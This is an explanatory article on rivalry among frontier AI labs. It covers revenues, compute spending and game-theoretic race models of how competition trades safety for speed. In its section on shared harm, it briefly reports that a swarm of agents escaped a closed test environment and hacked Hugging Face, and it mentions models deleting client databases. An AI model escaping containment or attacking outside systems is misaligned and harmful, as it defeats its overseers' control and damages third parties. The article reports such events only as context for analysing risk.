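# Competition between AI labs: market rivalry and the race to superhuman systems

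## What AI developers compete for

AI labs are the companies that build general-purpose artificial intelligence, the software behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that writes, codes and reasons on request. They compete for customers, revenue and a reputation for having the best product. Some of their leaders also expect to build an AI that surpasses human experts at almost everything, and believe that the first company to do so will gain a permanent lead over its rivals. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the commercial rivalry and the race to build such an AI are separate contests, and about how each affects safety.

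### The companies

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Three led the field in late 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the common good. Some of its leaders left and founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021 (Associated Press, *AI companies are barrelling toward huge Wall Street debuts*, 2026). Google can offer its Gemini models to people through its search engine, office software and phones.

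Some observers already narrow this list to two companies, but they disagree about which two. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Anthropic and Google, leaving out OpenAI because it has heavy losses and cannot yet raise money on the stock market. Eight days earlier, Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, had described a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

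Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI and its Grok models, trail the leaders. Both had released new models by July 2026, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) noted in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, but Pejic thinks neither matters much in the market. Microsoft and Amazon rely heavily on other companies' models. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France also train general-purpose models and release many of them with open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

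Safe Superintelligence fits none of these descriptions. For most of its life, it has competed for investors and researchers but not for customers. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it solely to build an AI far above human ability, and it had nothing ready to sell when Fortune (2025) wrote about it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had raised $7 billion and was possibly about to show its first product.

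### What there is to win

AI developers compete for both individual and business customers. According to Pejic, ChatGPT still leads among individual users, but Google is closing in. Anthropic leads among businesses. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated in June that businesses supplied 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them were paying it over $1 million a year. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses spend on direct access to models, which lets their own software use the AI. That is nearly double OpenAI's share. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its figure excludes the AI that Google bundles into its office and cloud products, so it probably overstates Anthropic's position.

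Anthropic took in $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI took in $10 billion. The gap is smaller in Parekh's November figures, with Anthropic's revenue running at $81 billion a year and OpenAI's still rising toward about $70 billion. The two companies' best public models have identical list prices and tie on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI. Labs care about such rankings because buyers, reporters and recruits look at them.

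Money matters more here than in most software businesses, because training and running a large model takes a vast amount of compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centers. By Parekh's count, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion on compute and OpenAI about $750 billion. This need for money explains the rush to the stock market. Anthropic's first public share sale, in November 2026, raised $107 billion together with a private placement. Months earlier, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) had said that listing first would bring an immediate advantage in getting chips, data centers and talent. Pejic writes that cash often translates directly into model quality. That is a commentator's rule of thumb, and Meta, which has plenty of cash but a weak position, doesn't fit it well.

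The rivals also do business with each other. Anthropic gets its compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Google therefore earns some money even when Claude takes a customer from Gemini.

Staff are scarcer than chips in one respect, because a researcher who joins one lab has usually turned down another. Fortune reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks new hires to tell rival companies why they said no.

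AI developers also compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superhuman systems. AGI is an AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though people use the term loosely. The Associated Press defines it as AI that can surpass humans at many tasks, which current models arguably already do. A superhuman system is stronger and outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Amodei has described this, Quartz reported, as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems smarter than Nobel laureates and working together at machine speed.

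Nobody had built a superhuman system by late November 2026. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which reports that both companies hold internal models far more powerful than anything on sale. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Even these models still fall short of surpassing people in virtually every field.

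Who builds superhuman AI first is usually said to matter because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without a human driving each step. If a lab's AI can do the lab's research, a small lead might grow into a large one before anyone else catches up. Anthropic told the public in June 2026 that its technology was heading this way, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's share registration document, concludes that AI that improves AI is the core of the business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it. The same research can therefore serve both market rivalry and the race to superhuman systems, and an outsider who watches a lab train a bigger model cannot easily tell which goal motivates the spending.

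AI developers also have motives other than profit. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) thought that such motives would nearly always favour caution, and so treated a purely profit-seeking company as the worst case. But a lab whose leaders believe they are more careful than their competitors has an ethical reason to hurry, because it would rather build a dangerous technology itself than leave it to a careless competitor.

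### Races, markets and arms races

In a winner-take-all race, the first to reach a goal gets nearly the whole reward and the others get little or nothing. For example, if two families want the same flat, the first to sign the lease gets it, even if the other arrives only ten minutes later. Both families therefore have a reason to sign before anyone has inspected the boiler.

Two bakeries on one street, by contrast, compete for market share. If one improves its bread, a fifty-fifty split of the trade might become sixty-forty, but the other still sells to its forty percent and can try a better recipe next month. In this kind of competition, each firm earns according to how good its product is relative to its rivals', and no final prize ends the contest. Speed still matters because the better loaf brings extra sales, but a month's delay loses a bakery only about a month's worth of customers.

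An arms race is a third kind of competition, in which each side builds up its strength because the other does, to avoid being the weaker party. If two neighbouring countries each add ten warships, both have paid for the ships but the balance between them hasn't changed. Neither side has won a prize, and no customer has a better product. Newspapers often use "AI arms race" to describe companies outspending each other on data centers. Those companies do match one another's moves, but they sell what they build, and their revenue comes from customers who can stop buying.

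Real contests mix these types. Askell and colleagues used the term "technological race" for any contest to develop something new in which first place earns the most and each later place earns less. The definition covers everything from contests where the leader gains a slight advantage to those where the winner takes everything. They also described a perpetual R&D race, which has no endpoint and in which each competitor tries to stay ahead of the others. Their argument requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they acknowledged that this advantage may not exist, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and in many industries they have done better than the pioneers.

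In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that being first with a technology usually brings no lasting, decisive advantage. Edison, Benz and Ford got rich, but nobody "won" electricity or the car in a sense that still matters, and every developed country now has both. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes, though somewhat worse ones. Alexander thought AI was more like the bombers, since a lab two years behind still has a model, though a worse one. The exception would be a threshold past which an AI improves itself so fast that the second lab to reach it is too late. He was sceptical that the AI methods of 2023 would produce such a threshold, partly because compute was so often the bottleneck. Three years later the labs are planning around self-improvement,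 though AI could speed up research without creating a threshold that sharp.

Whether competition between AI labs is winner-take-all depends on what they are competing for. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called such an outcome unlikely in the competition for investors' money, because large funds will buy a stake in every major AI company. A lab could share investors and customers with its rivals for years and still face a winner-take-all race to a superhuman system.

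### Where speed and safety compete

Safety work is the effort to make a model do what its developers and users intend, resist misuse and stay under human control. It uses the same chips, researchers and time as the rest of a lab's work. A chip being used overnight to test a model for deception cannot also train the next model or serve paying customers. A researcher who is good at working out why a model cheats would usually be good at making it more capable too. Testing also takes time. If a lab with a two-month lead spends three months on extra tests that its rival skips, it ends up a month behind.

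Askell and colleagues listed other sacrifices a careful company may make, such as declining to build some products or limiting performance, as when a maker of self-driving cars caps their speed. Their argument holds even if safety work contributes to progress, as long as the same money and people would speed up progress more if used elsewhere. Some safety work improves the product, because customers dislike a model that ignores instructions, and Safe Superintelligence says publicly that it treats safety and capability as a single engineering problem.

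Security and safety work can slow AI developers down. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, to allow more security work on a recent model. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Employees at both companies nonetheless told Mills they feared executives would put profits first.

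### Harm to the firm and harm to everyone

The possible harms from AI range from embarrassment to human extinction. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dangers that Anthropic disclosed to investors, including models that take harmful actions on their own, criminals who use models to write malware, misuse in biology, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The effects of competition depend less on the type of accident than on who bears the losses.

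Some harm is private, meaning that it falls mainly on the firm and its customers. If a model deletes a client's database, the client leaves, perhaps sues, and tells others. The lab suffers most of the damage, so it has a selfish reason to prevent it, and competition from a safer product gives it another. Shared harm falls on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues used the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. AI has already caused shared harm. In the summer of 2026, as Martin recounts in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A victim like Hugging Face can at least sue, and a court can make the company at fault pay for the damage.

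That mechanism fails in a catastrophe. If an AI disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue the company. Suppose instead that it did $20 trillion of damage and wiped out a company worth $1.2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's market value in late November. The owners would lose their whole stake but bear only 6 percent of the loss. Insurance cannot cover the rest. Anthropic itself warned, in a passage Nolan quotes, that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic incident.

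This does not make the people at the labs indifferent to the risk. They would die too if AI destroyed humanity, and Amodei has put the probability of that at between 10 and 25 percent. But someone who takes their own death entirely seriously can still give too little weight to the deaths of eight billion others.

Amodei's figure is a total probability over an unspecified period. Economists who model such dangers mostly use the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a year adds up to a 9.6 percent chance over ten years, slightly less than 10 percent because each year's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened before. If Amodei's range covered a decade with a constant hazard, that hazard would be between about 1 and 2.8 percent a year. The measure is useful because a lab's decisions can change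 both the hazard, for example by cutting tests, and how long the world is exposed to it.

### The two questions

Competition between AI developers raises two separate questions. One is whether it makes them take more risk than they otherwise would. The other is whether it would lead them to build superhuman systems or stop them earlier, for instance because the next model costs more to build than customers will pay for it. Competition might make every product a little less safe, yet developers might run out of money well before they build anything superhuman. It might also reward careful work at each step and still lead to superhuman systems. If the risk is excessive, it also matters whether rivals can stop together, since Martin reads both Anthropic and OpenAI as unwilling to slow down alone.

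One claim is that competing for market share differs from racing to build superhuman systems. A lab that wants customers needs a model somewhat better or cheaper than its competitor's, and it can keep earning money that way without ever building an AI that surpasses people at everything. On this view, the pressure to take the most dangerous steps comes from the belief that the race has a final prize, not from ordinary commerce.

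## How a race for a single prize erodes safety

Economists studied contests with a final prize long before AI labs existed, because only one inventor can patent an invention. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled identical firms that each pay for research at the start. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and a firm's chance of being first equals its share of all the research effort. Extra spending helps a firm partly by taking the prize from a rival, which gains the group nothing, so the firms spend more than is best for them as a group. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, showed that such competition can push innovation past the level best for society. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, let two competitors react to each other during the race and found that the winner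 often behaves as if it had no rival. When they added luck, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), competitors tried harder as the gap between them narrowed, and the leader tried harder than the follower.

In these models, a loser wastes its research money, but the invention harms nobody. Models of AI races add the possibility that the winner causes a disaster.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which stands for its talent, money and other resources, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended,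 so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that expects to be worthless once a rival wins has an enmity close to 1, even if it doesn't dislike the rival.

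Suppose both teams know each other's capabilities. Team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 1.2, and enmity is 0.5. If A chose a safety level of 0.8, its score would be 0.7, and B could beat it with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to B, while losing would be worth only 0.4, so B would do it. A can prevent this by lowering its own safety level to 0.6, which raises its score to 0.9. B would then need a safety level below 0.3 to win, and winning that way would be worth less to B than the 0.3 it gets by losing. B therefore lets A win, with a 40 percent chance of disaster.

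The same reasoning gives a general rule for the equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice:

winner's safety level = lead in capability ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 1, A's lead of 0.3 would allow a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be 70 percent. With an enmity of 0.3 or less, A could take every precaution and still win. If the teams were exactly level, the winner would take no precautions. A would rather be safe, but any extra caution would let B overtake it by being even less careful.

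Large leads are more common when teams differ a lot in capability, so the danger falls as capability becomes more important relative to corner-cutting. Armstrong and colleagues model this by treating every capability between 0 and some maximum as equally likely. With two teams, full knowledge and an enmity of 1, their formula gives an average disaster risk of 67 percent if the maximum is 1 and 42 percent if it is 2.

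### Why knowing more can be worse

That 42 percent falls to 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and to zero if the teams don't know even that.

In a race between two teams, a team that knows neither side's capability has an even chance of winning. Cutting its safety level by one percentage point would raise that chance by half a point, but would also add a point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain only just matches the loss, so the team has no reason to cut. A team that knows only its own capability will cut safety if it is weak, and disasters then happen when both teams turn out to be weak. When both teams know each other's capability as well as their own, two strong teams will also cut safety if they are close in capability.

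Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk in both risky cases, from 33 to 19 percent when teams know only their own capability and from 42 to 23 percent when they know each other's.

These results depend on the higher score always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a team with a lower score sometimes wins. Knowing about rivals is then more dangerous than not knowing only when contest sensitivity is high, meaning that a lead strongly raises a competitor's chance of winning or its share of the reward. Teams cut corners when they discover they are close, but can relax if they discover they are far apart. Luck weakens the temptation to cut corners, especially for close rivals. In one set of calculations, knowing about rivals became safer than not knowing once a team with a score advantage of 0.1 won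 less than about 65 percent of the time.

Secrecy can also make a competitor rush when it doesn't need to. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American missile programme of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

AI labs are only partly open with one another, since rivals can test the models a lab sells but not the stronger ones it keeps to itself. Whether more openness would make them safer depends on how decisive a small lead would be, which nobody can observe until someone has won the race.

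Experiments in which volunteers play patent races for money give mixed support to the idea that close rivals try hardest. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that players put in the most effort when tied and the least when behind. But in an earlier test of the Harris and Vickers model, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, effort mostly did not vary with the gap between players as predicted, and leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind. Both experiments measured effort, so neither shows directly whether close rivals would give up safety.

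### Deploying at an expected loss

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a much worse disaster would not make everyone more careful.

Tan starts from real options theory, which treats the chance to invest as valuable in itself. A firm that waits can learn more before spending money it can't get back, so uncertainty normally encourages delay. The danger that a rival will invest first makes waiting less attractive. Tan writes mainly about the United States and China, but the same payoffs can describe two labs deciding whether to deploy AGI.

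For example, suppose AGI would be worth 25 to the lab that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Developing it costs 10. It has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and if it is not, each lab loses 100 in the resulting catastrophe. A lab that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10, or −10, so on an ordinary calculation it should not deploy. But if it holds back and its rival deploys, it still faces the 20 percent chance of losing 100 and gets nothing in return. Its expected payoff is then −20, so deploying is the less bad choice.

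Now make the catastrophe ten times worse. Deploying first gives −190 and holding back gives −200. Both numbers are terrible, but the difference between them is still 10. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In symbols, V is the value of AGI, I the investment, π the probability that the AGI is safe, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each lab:

deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

hold back while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)D

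The catastrophe term is the same on both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. A lab deploys whenever V exceeds I/π, which is 12.5 in the example, however large D is. Deployment has a positive expected value only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, which is 37.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a lab there deploys even though it expects a loss. When D rises to 1,000, the top of the region moves from 37.5 to 262.5 while the bottom stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of V in which labs deploy at an expected loss.

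The probability of a catastrophe still matters, because a lab earns nothing from an unsafe AGI. If the chance of safety fell from 80 to 40 percent, the lower threshold would double to 25. But labs would not slow down after a smaller disaster that only convinced them a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. Tan therefore doubts that such "warning shots" would end the race unless governments responded by changing the payoffs.

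Tan's equations also cover a lab that hurries because it thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it believes that its own AGI is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. By its own estimate, deploying first cuts the chance of a catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 when D, the size of the catastrophe, is 100. That covers the whole investment, so the lab would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value. In this case a larger D affects the decision in the wrong direction, by making the lab hurry more.

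### What liability and prize-sharing change

Tan compares the race with what a planner acting for both labs would do. The planner counts the loss from a catastrophe twice, once for each lab, and would wait until AGI was worth 62.5. Even that threshold is too low if the players are companies, because it leaves out the harm to everyone else.

Under private liability, a lab that deploys an unsafe AGI pays a penalty and its rival does not. The penalty reduces only the payoff from deploying, so it does not cancel out when the lab compares deploying with not deploying. A penalty of 50 would raise the lower threshold from 12.5 to 25. Raising it to the planner's threshold of 62.5 would take a penalty of 200, twice each lab's loss from the catastrophe.

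Tan accepts that no company or government could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe as collateral. Tan instead proposes that labs deposit a large sum before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. The money is collected in advance because nobody might be left to collect it after a catastrophe. In the equations, by contrast, a lab pays the penalty only if its AGI turns out to be unsafe, so a regulator cannot use the figure of twice the damage to set the size of the deposit.

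Sharing the prize leaves the losing lab better off. If the lab that holds back receives 40 percent of AGI's value, the lower threshold in the example also rises to 62.5. The suicide region disappears, because a lab now deploys only when it expects to gain. With an equal split, neither lab has any reason to be first, since each would rather let the other pay for the investment and then collect half the value.

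*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) finds a similar effect in the Armstrong model. Under a windfall clause, AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner gives half its prize to a cause that every team values 60 percent as much as winning the money itself. An enmity of 1 then acts like an enmity of about 0.63, and a lead of 0.3 supports a safety level of 0.48 instead of 0.3. Companies gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous, because they all benefit from the lower risk. But the clause only works if the winner keeps its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such profits might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal case against it.

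### What if the assumptions are wrong?

Tan's result depends most on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. Tan openly states that the model describes a race already under way, in which the other side accelerates by default. If neither lab deployed in the original example, both would get 0, which is better than the −10 from deploying, so a lab that trusted its rival to wait would also wait.

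Holding back might also give the rival time to make its AGI safer. If the rival used that time to raise the chance of safety from 80 to 90 percent, and a catastrophe counts as −1,000, a lab would expect a payoff of −100 from holding back and −190 from deploying first. The size of the catastrophe now matters a great deal. Tan's thresholds leave out this benefit of waiting because they compare payoffs at a single moment. Tan allows that a lab could be careful if reliable monitoring showed that its rival was years from deploying. As the rival got close, however, the same monitoring could set off a rush to deploy.

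*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extends the Armstrong model so that disaster can be much worse than losing, and reaches a more hopeful result. It models countries, but the mathematics would be the same for companies. Each side either races, with a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins, or pauses to maximise safety. A side that pauses can still win, though less often. For two equally capable sides in a winner-take-all race where luck plays only a small part, the paper's formulas imply that racing against a rival that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. Even so, neither side gains by abandoning a joint pause once a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each side does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do. Above that range, each side would pause even if the other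 raced.

In two other models from 2026, fear of disaster can also slow a race. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab bears part of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the potential loss still has some effect on how fast it chooses to go. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where two firms choose how fast to advance, a higher hazard favours slowing down.

The cancellation also requires a catastrophe to hurt both labs equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who skip safety move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out only their own gains. Under that assumption, a lab in Tan's example would wait until AGI was worth 37.5, when it expected to break even. Even a small difference in harm can matter if the catastrophe is large enough. If the rival suffered 90 percent as much as the lab that deployed, the threshold would be only 15 for a catastrophe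 costing 100, but 37.5 for one costing 1,000. The assumption of equal harm fits human extinction best, since that would hit everyone at the labs equally. It could also fit a smaller accident, because governments might respond by banning the technology for every company, as Bova and colleagues point out.

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, which probably makes their model too optimistic about AI labs. Every lab trains and tests powerful models, so any lab could cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races become more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter too, because each side gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. When enmity is 1 and teams know nothing about capabilities, giving both sides equal influence over the risk can halve the safety level they choose.

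Safety work that also improves the product may slow a team less than the model assumes. Suppose that each unit of safety reduced a team's score by only half a unit. With an enmity of 1, team A's lead of 0.3 would then let it choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3. If safety didn't slow the team at all, A could be completely safe. This helps only with problems that customers or researchers want fixed anyway. Customers are unlikely to notice that a lab skipped a month of tests for rare kinds of deception, so a race would still pressure labs to cut those tests.

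The remaining assumption is that second place is worth little or nothing. In the Armstrong model, a team that still benefits a lot when another team wins has low enmity and therefore little reason to cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rivalry between states, gives a similar result. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

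A lab can come second in today's AI market and still earn a lot. OpenAI's $10 billion in third-quarter revenue was 37 percent of its combined total with Anthropic. If two labs divided the value of AGI in the same proportions, the lower threshold in Tan's example would rise from 12.5 to about 48, shrinking the suicide region to between 48 and 60. Tan instead assumes that the loser would get close to nothing, because the first AGI would dominate every field from research to military power.

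## How competition for market share changes the incentive to advance

Tan's two labs rush because whichever comes second gets almost nothing. Few businesses work like that. The claim that competing for market share differs from racing to build a superhuman system has three premises:

1. A market has no finish line.
2. The runner-up earns money too.
3. Customers compare products, so a lab's sales depend on how good its model is next to its rivals' models.

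If all three are true, labs could compete as hard over today's models as over models ten times better, in the same way that two airlines can compete over a route for decades without either flying faster planes. The labs would have no need to build a superhuman system.

An essay in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, supports the first premise by criticizing the word "race" for implying a finish line that AI competition does not have. OpenAI's revenue already shows that a company in second place can earn a lot. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) offers some further support, with evidence that developers' models can perform similarly overall while keeping different strengths, and that people use many different models. The paper cautions that differences in test results may not matter much to users. If they do, a lab with a slightly weaker model can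 keep the customers who value that model's strengths.

The claim that only relative quality matters is the weakest of the three. Better models also get used for work that no model could do before, so both labs can sell more when both improve. *The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned draft paper, explains why some customers keep wanting better models. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the task. It will finish a ten-step task about 90 percent of the time but a hundred-step task only 37 percent. If it gets 99.9 percent of steps right, it will finish the hundred-step task 90 percent of the time. A household that only needs ten-step tasks gains a little, but a company can now hand over jobs ten times as long.

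### How small advances add up

The main reply to the market argument is that labs could build a superhuman system without aiming for it. Suppose two labs with equal models split 100 customers, and each upgrade wins five customers until the other lab matches it. Lab A upgrades and leads 55 to 45, then Lab B upgrades and the split returns to 50–50. After twenty rounds the split is still 50–50, but both models are twenty upgrades better. If the twentieth upgrade produces a superhuman system, the labs will have built it while trying only to win five more customers.

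The usual worry about a lab that stops training better models is that competitors will catch up, undercut its prices and take its customers, as the blogger thomaaaskirk describes in *Unit economics vs. the singularity*. The people running the labs feel this pressure. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they can't safely slow on their own.

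*The Power Game* contains a formal version of this reply. Two labs with equal models decide how much compute to spend on training. The gain from a small advance is proportional to its size, but the compute it requires grows with the square of its size. If an advance of one unit would gain 10 and require compute worth 10, an advance of a tenth of a unit would gain 1 and require compute worth only 0.1. A small enough advance is therefore always worth making, so at least one of the two labs will advance. In this model, the incentive to advance is four times as strong when labs can sell a capability repeatedly as when they compete to solve a problem once. This result, which seems to reverse the market argument, depends on the strong assumption that repeat sales are winner-take-all in every period, with the better lab earning the full difference in quality and the other earning nothing.

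*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues more broadly that going faster is plausibly the better choice whatever competitors do, because a lab that accelerates gains a large lead if they hold back and avoids becoming obsolete if they accelerate too. This argument leaves out the danger of the technology itself. A lab that expects the next upgrade to destroy the whole industry has a selfish reason not to make it, at least if its rival would hold back too. Whether labs ever stop upgrading therefore depends on how the gain from one more step compares with the risk.

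### How far two firms go without a prize

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model that comparison for two firms in a market with no final prize. Both firms' technologies improve at the same constant rate until the firms stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. It still earns money from what it has built, but less if its rival keeps improving. The risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits depends on the more advanced technology, and disappears once both firms stop.

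In one version, which they call a score contest, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by the value of its own technology. Four numbers describe the market:

- *b* is the rate at which a firm's profit grows as its own technology improves, if its market share stays the same.
- *g* is the share sensitivity. When *g* is 1, a lead of one unit turns a 50–50 split into 73–27.
- *h* is the hazard at the start.
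- *k* is the rate at which the hazard grows as the technology advances.

Consider two level firms that could each go slightly further. A small step makes a firm's own product more valuable, which raises its profit at the rate *b*. It also attracts customers, which raises profit at the rate *g*/2. The gain is only half of *g* because a firm with half the market has only the other half left to win. The step also exposes the firm to the current hazard, which could wipe out everything it would earn later. Each firm prefers to continue while *b* + *g*/2 is larger than the hazard. The two are equal at the stopping ceiling:

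ceiling = (1/*k*) ln((*b* + *g*/2)/*h*)

The interest rate doesn't appear in this formula because a higher rate reduces the present value of both the profits a step would add and the profits a disaster would destroy, and it reduces them by the same proportion. More patient shareholders would therefore not change the ceiling.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the formula with *b* = 0.3, *h* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.4. For each of three values of share sensitivity, the table gives the ceiling and the chance of a disaster before two firms reach it.

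| Share sensitivity (*g*) | Market split after a one-unit lead | Ceiling | Chance of disaster on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 73–27 | 3.5 | 78% |
| 2 | 88–12 | 4.7 | 94% |

At a share sensitivity of 0, customers ignore quality differences, and each firm advances only as far as the growing value of its own product justifies. At a sensitivity of 1, competition for customers can push the technology more than three times as far, even though there is no final prize and both firms earn money for as long as they survive.

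The pressure to advance remains even when only relative quality matters. Suppose *b* is 0, so the two firms divide a fixed amount of money. With a share sensitivity of 1, Fudenberg and Koh's bounds put the final level of technology between 0.9 and 2.3. The firms' combined profits do not grow, but reaching that level carries a 20 to 53 percent risk of disaster. The market argument would succeed if customers cared less about quality. With the same hazard, neither firm would advance if a one-unit lead moved the split no further than 60–40.

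The model also predicts that upgrades eventually stop. At the ceiling, each firm would rather stop if it knew that its rival would stop too. Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. The firm that stops first then knows that its rival will notice and also prefer to stop, so neither goes past the ceiling. Accelerating is better whatever competitors do, but only below the ceiling. Stopping becomes harder when firms learn about each other's decisions late.

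The formula does not specify the level at which a system becomes superhuman. Whether the ceiling is below or above that level depends heavily on how quickly the danger grows. If *k* were 0.8 instead of 0.4, every ceiling in the table would be half as high. If *k* were 0, so that more advanced technology was no more dangerous, the same firms would never stop. The ceiling also depends on what firms believe about the hazard. Real labs, unlike the firms in the model, do not know the hazard exactly. If both firms in the model thought the hazard was half its true size, their ceiling would rise by 1.7 units at any share sensitivity.

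Even with correct beliefs, the firms count only their own lost profits, so they accept risks that the public might not. A monopolist would do this too. Better technology is profitable even when firms don't compete for customers, so they still run a 22 percent chance of disaster at a share sensitivity of 0. Competition for customers adds to that risk.

### Why a steep contest can make one firm stop early

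Higher share sensitivity always raises the ceiling, but the firms don't always reach it. In Fudenberg and Koh's calculations, the firms stop together at the ceiling when share sensitivity is low. Once it passes about 1.8, one firm stops first and lets the other get ahead.

The firm that stops first gives up customers to make its rival stop sooner. In a steep contest, a small lead captures most of the market, so once the rival pulls ahead it has few customers left to win. The hazard keeps growing, so the rival stops soon afterwards. The same lead in a shallow contest leaves many customers to win. Near the ceiling, if the first firm stops slightly earlier, its rival's stopping point moves forward by less than half that amount when share sensitivity is 1, and by about two-thirds of it when share sensitivity is 2.

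At a share sensitivity of 2 and a discount rate of 0.1, the first firm in the model stops at about 3.9 and its rival at about 4.2, instead of both continuing to 4.7. The first firm gets only 38 percent of the market, but the chance that both firms survive rises from about 6 to 12 percent, which makes giving up market share worthwhile. Everyone else benefits little, because the technology still advances further than the 3.5 units it reached when competition was weaker.

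This deal depends on the first firm stopping permanently. If it could restart whenever it liked, its rival would have to worry about being overtaken. Fudenberg and Koh justify the assumption by citing the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure, but a lab that stops training larger models for six months could presumably keep its staff and chips.

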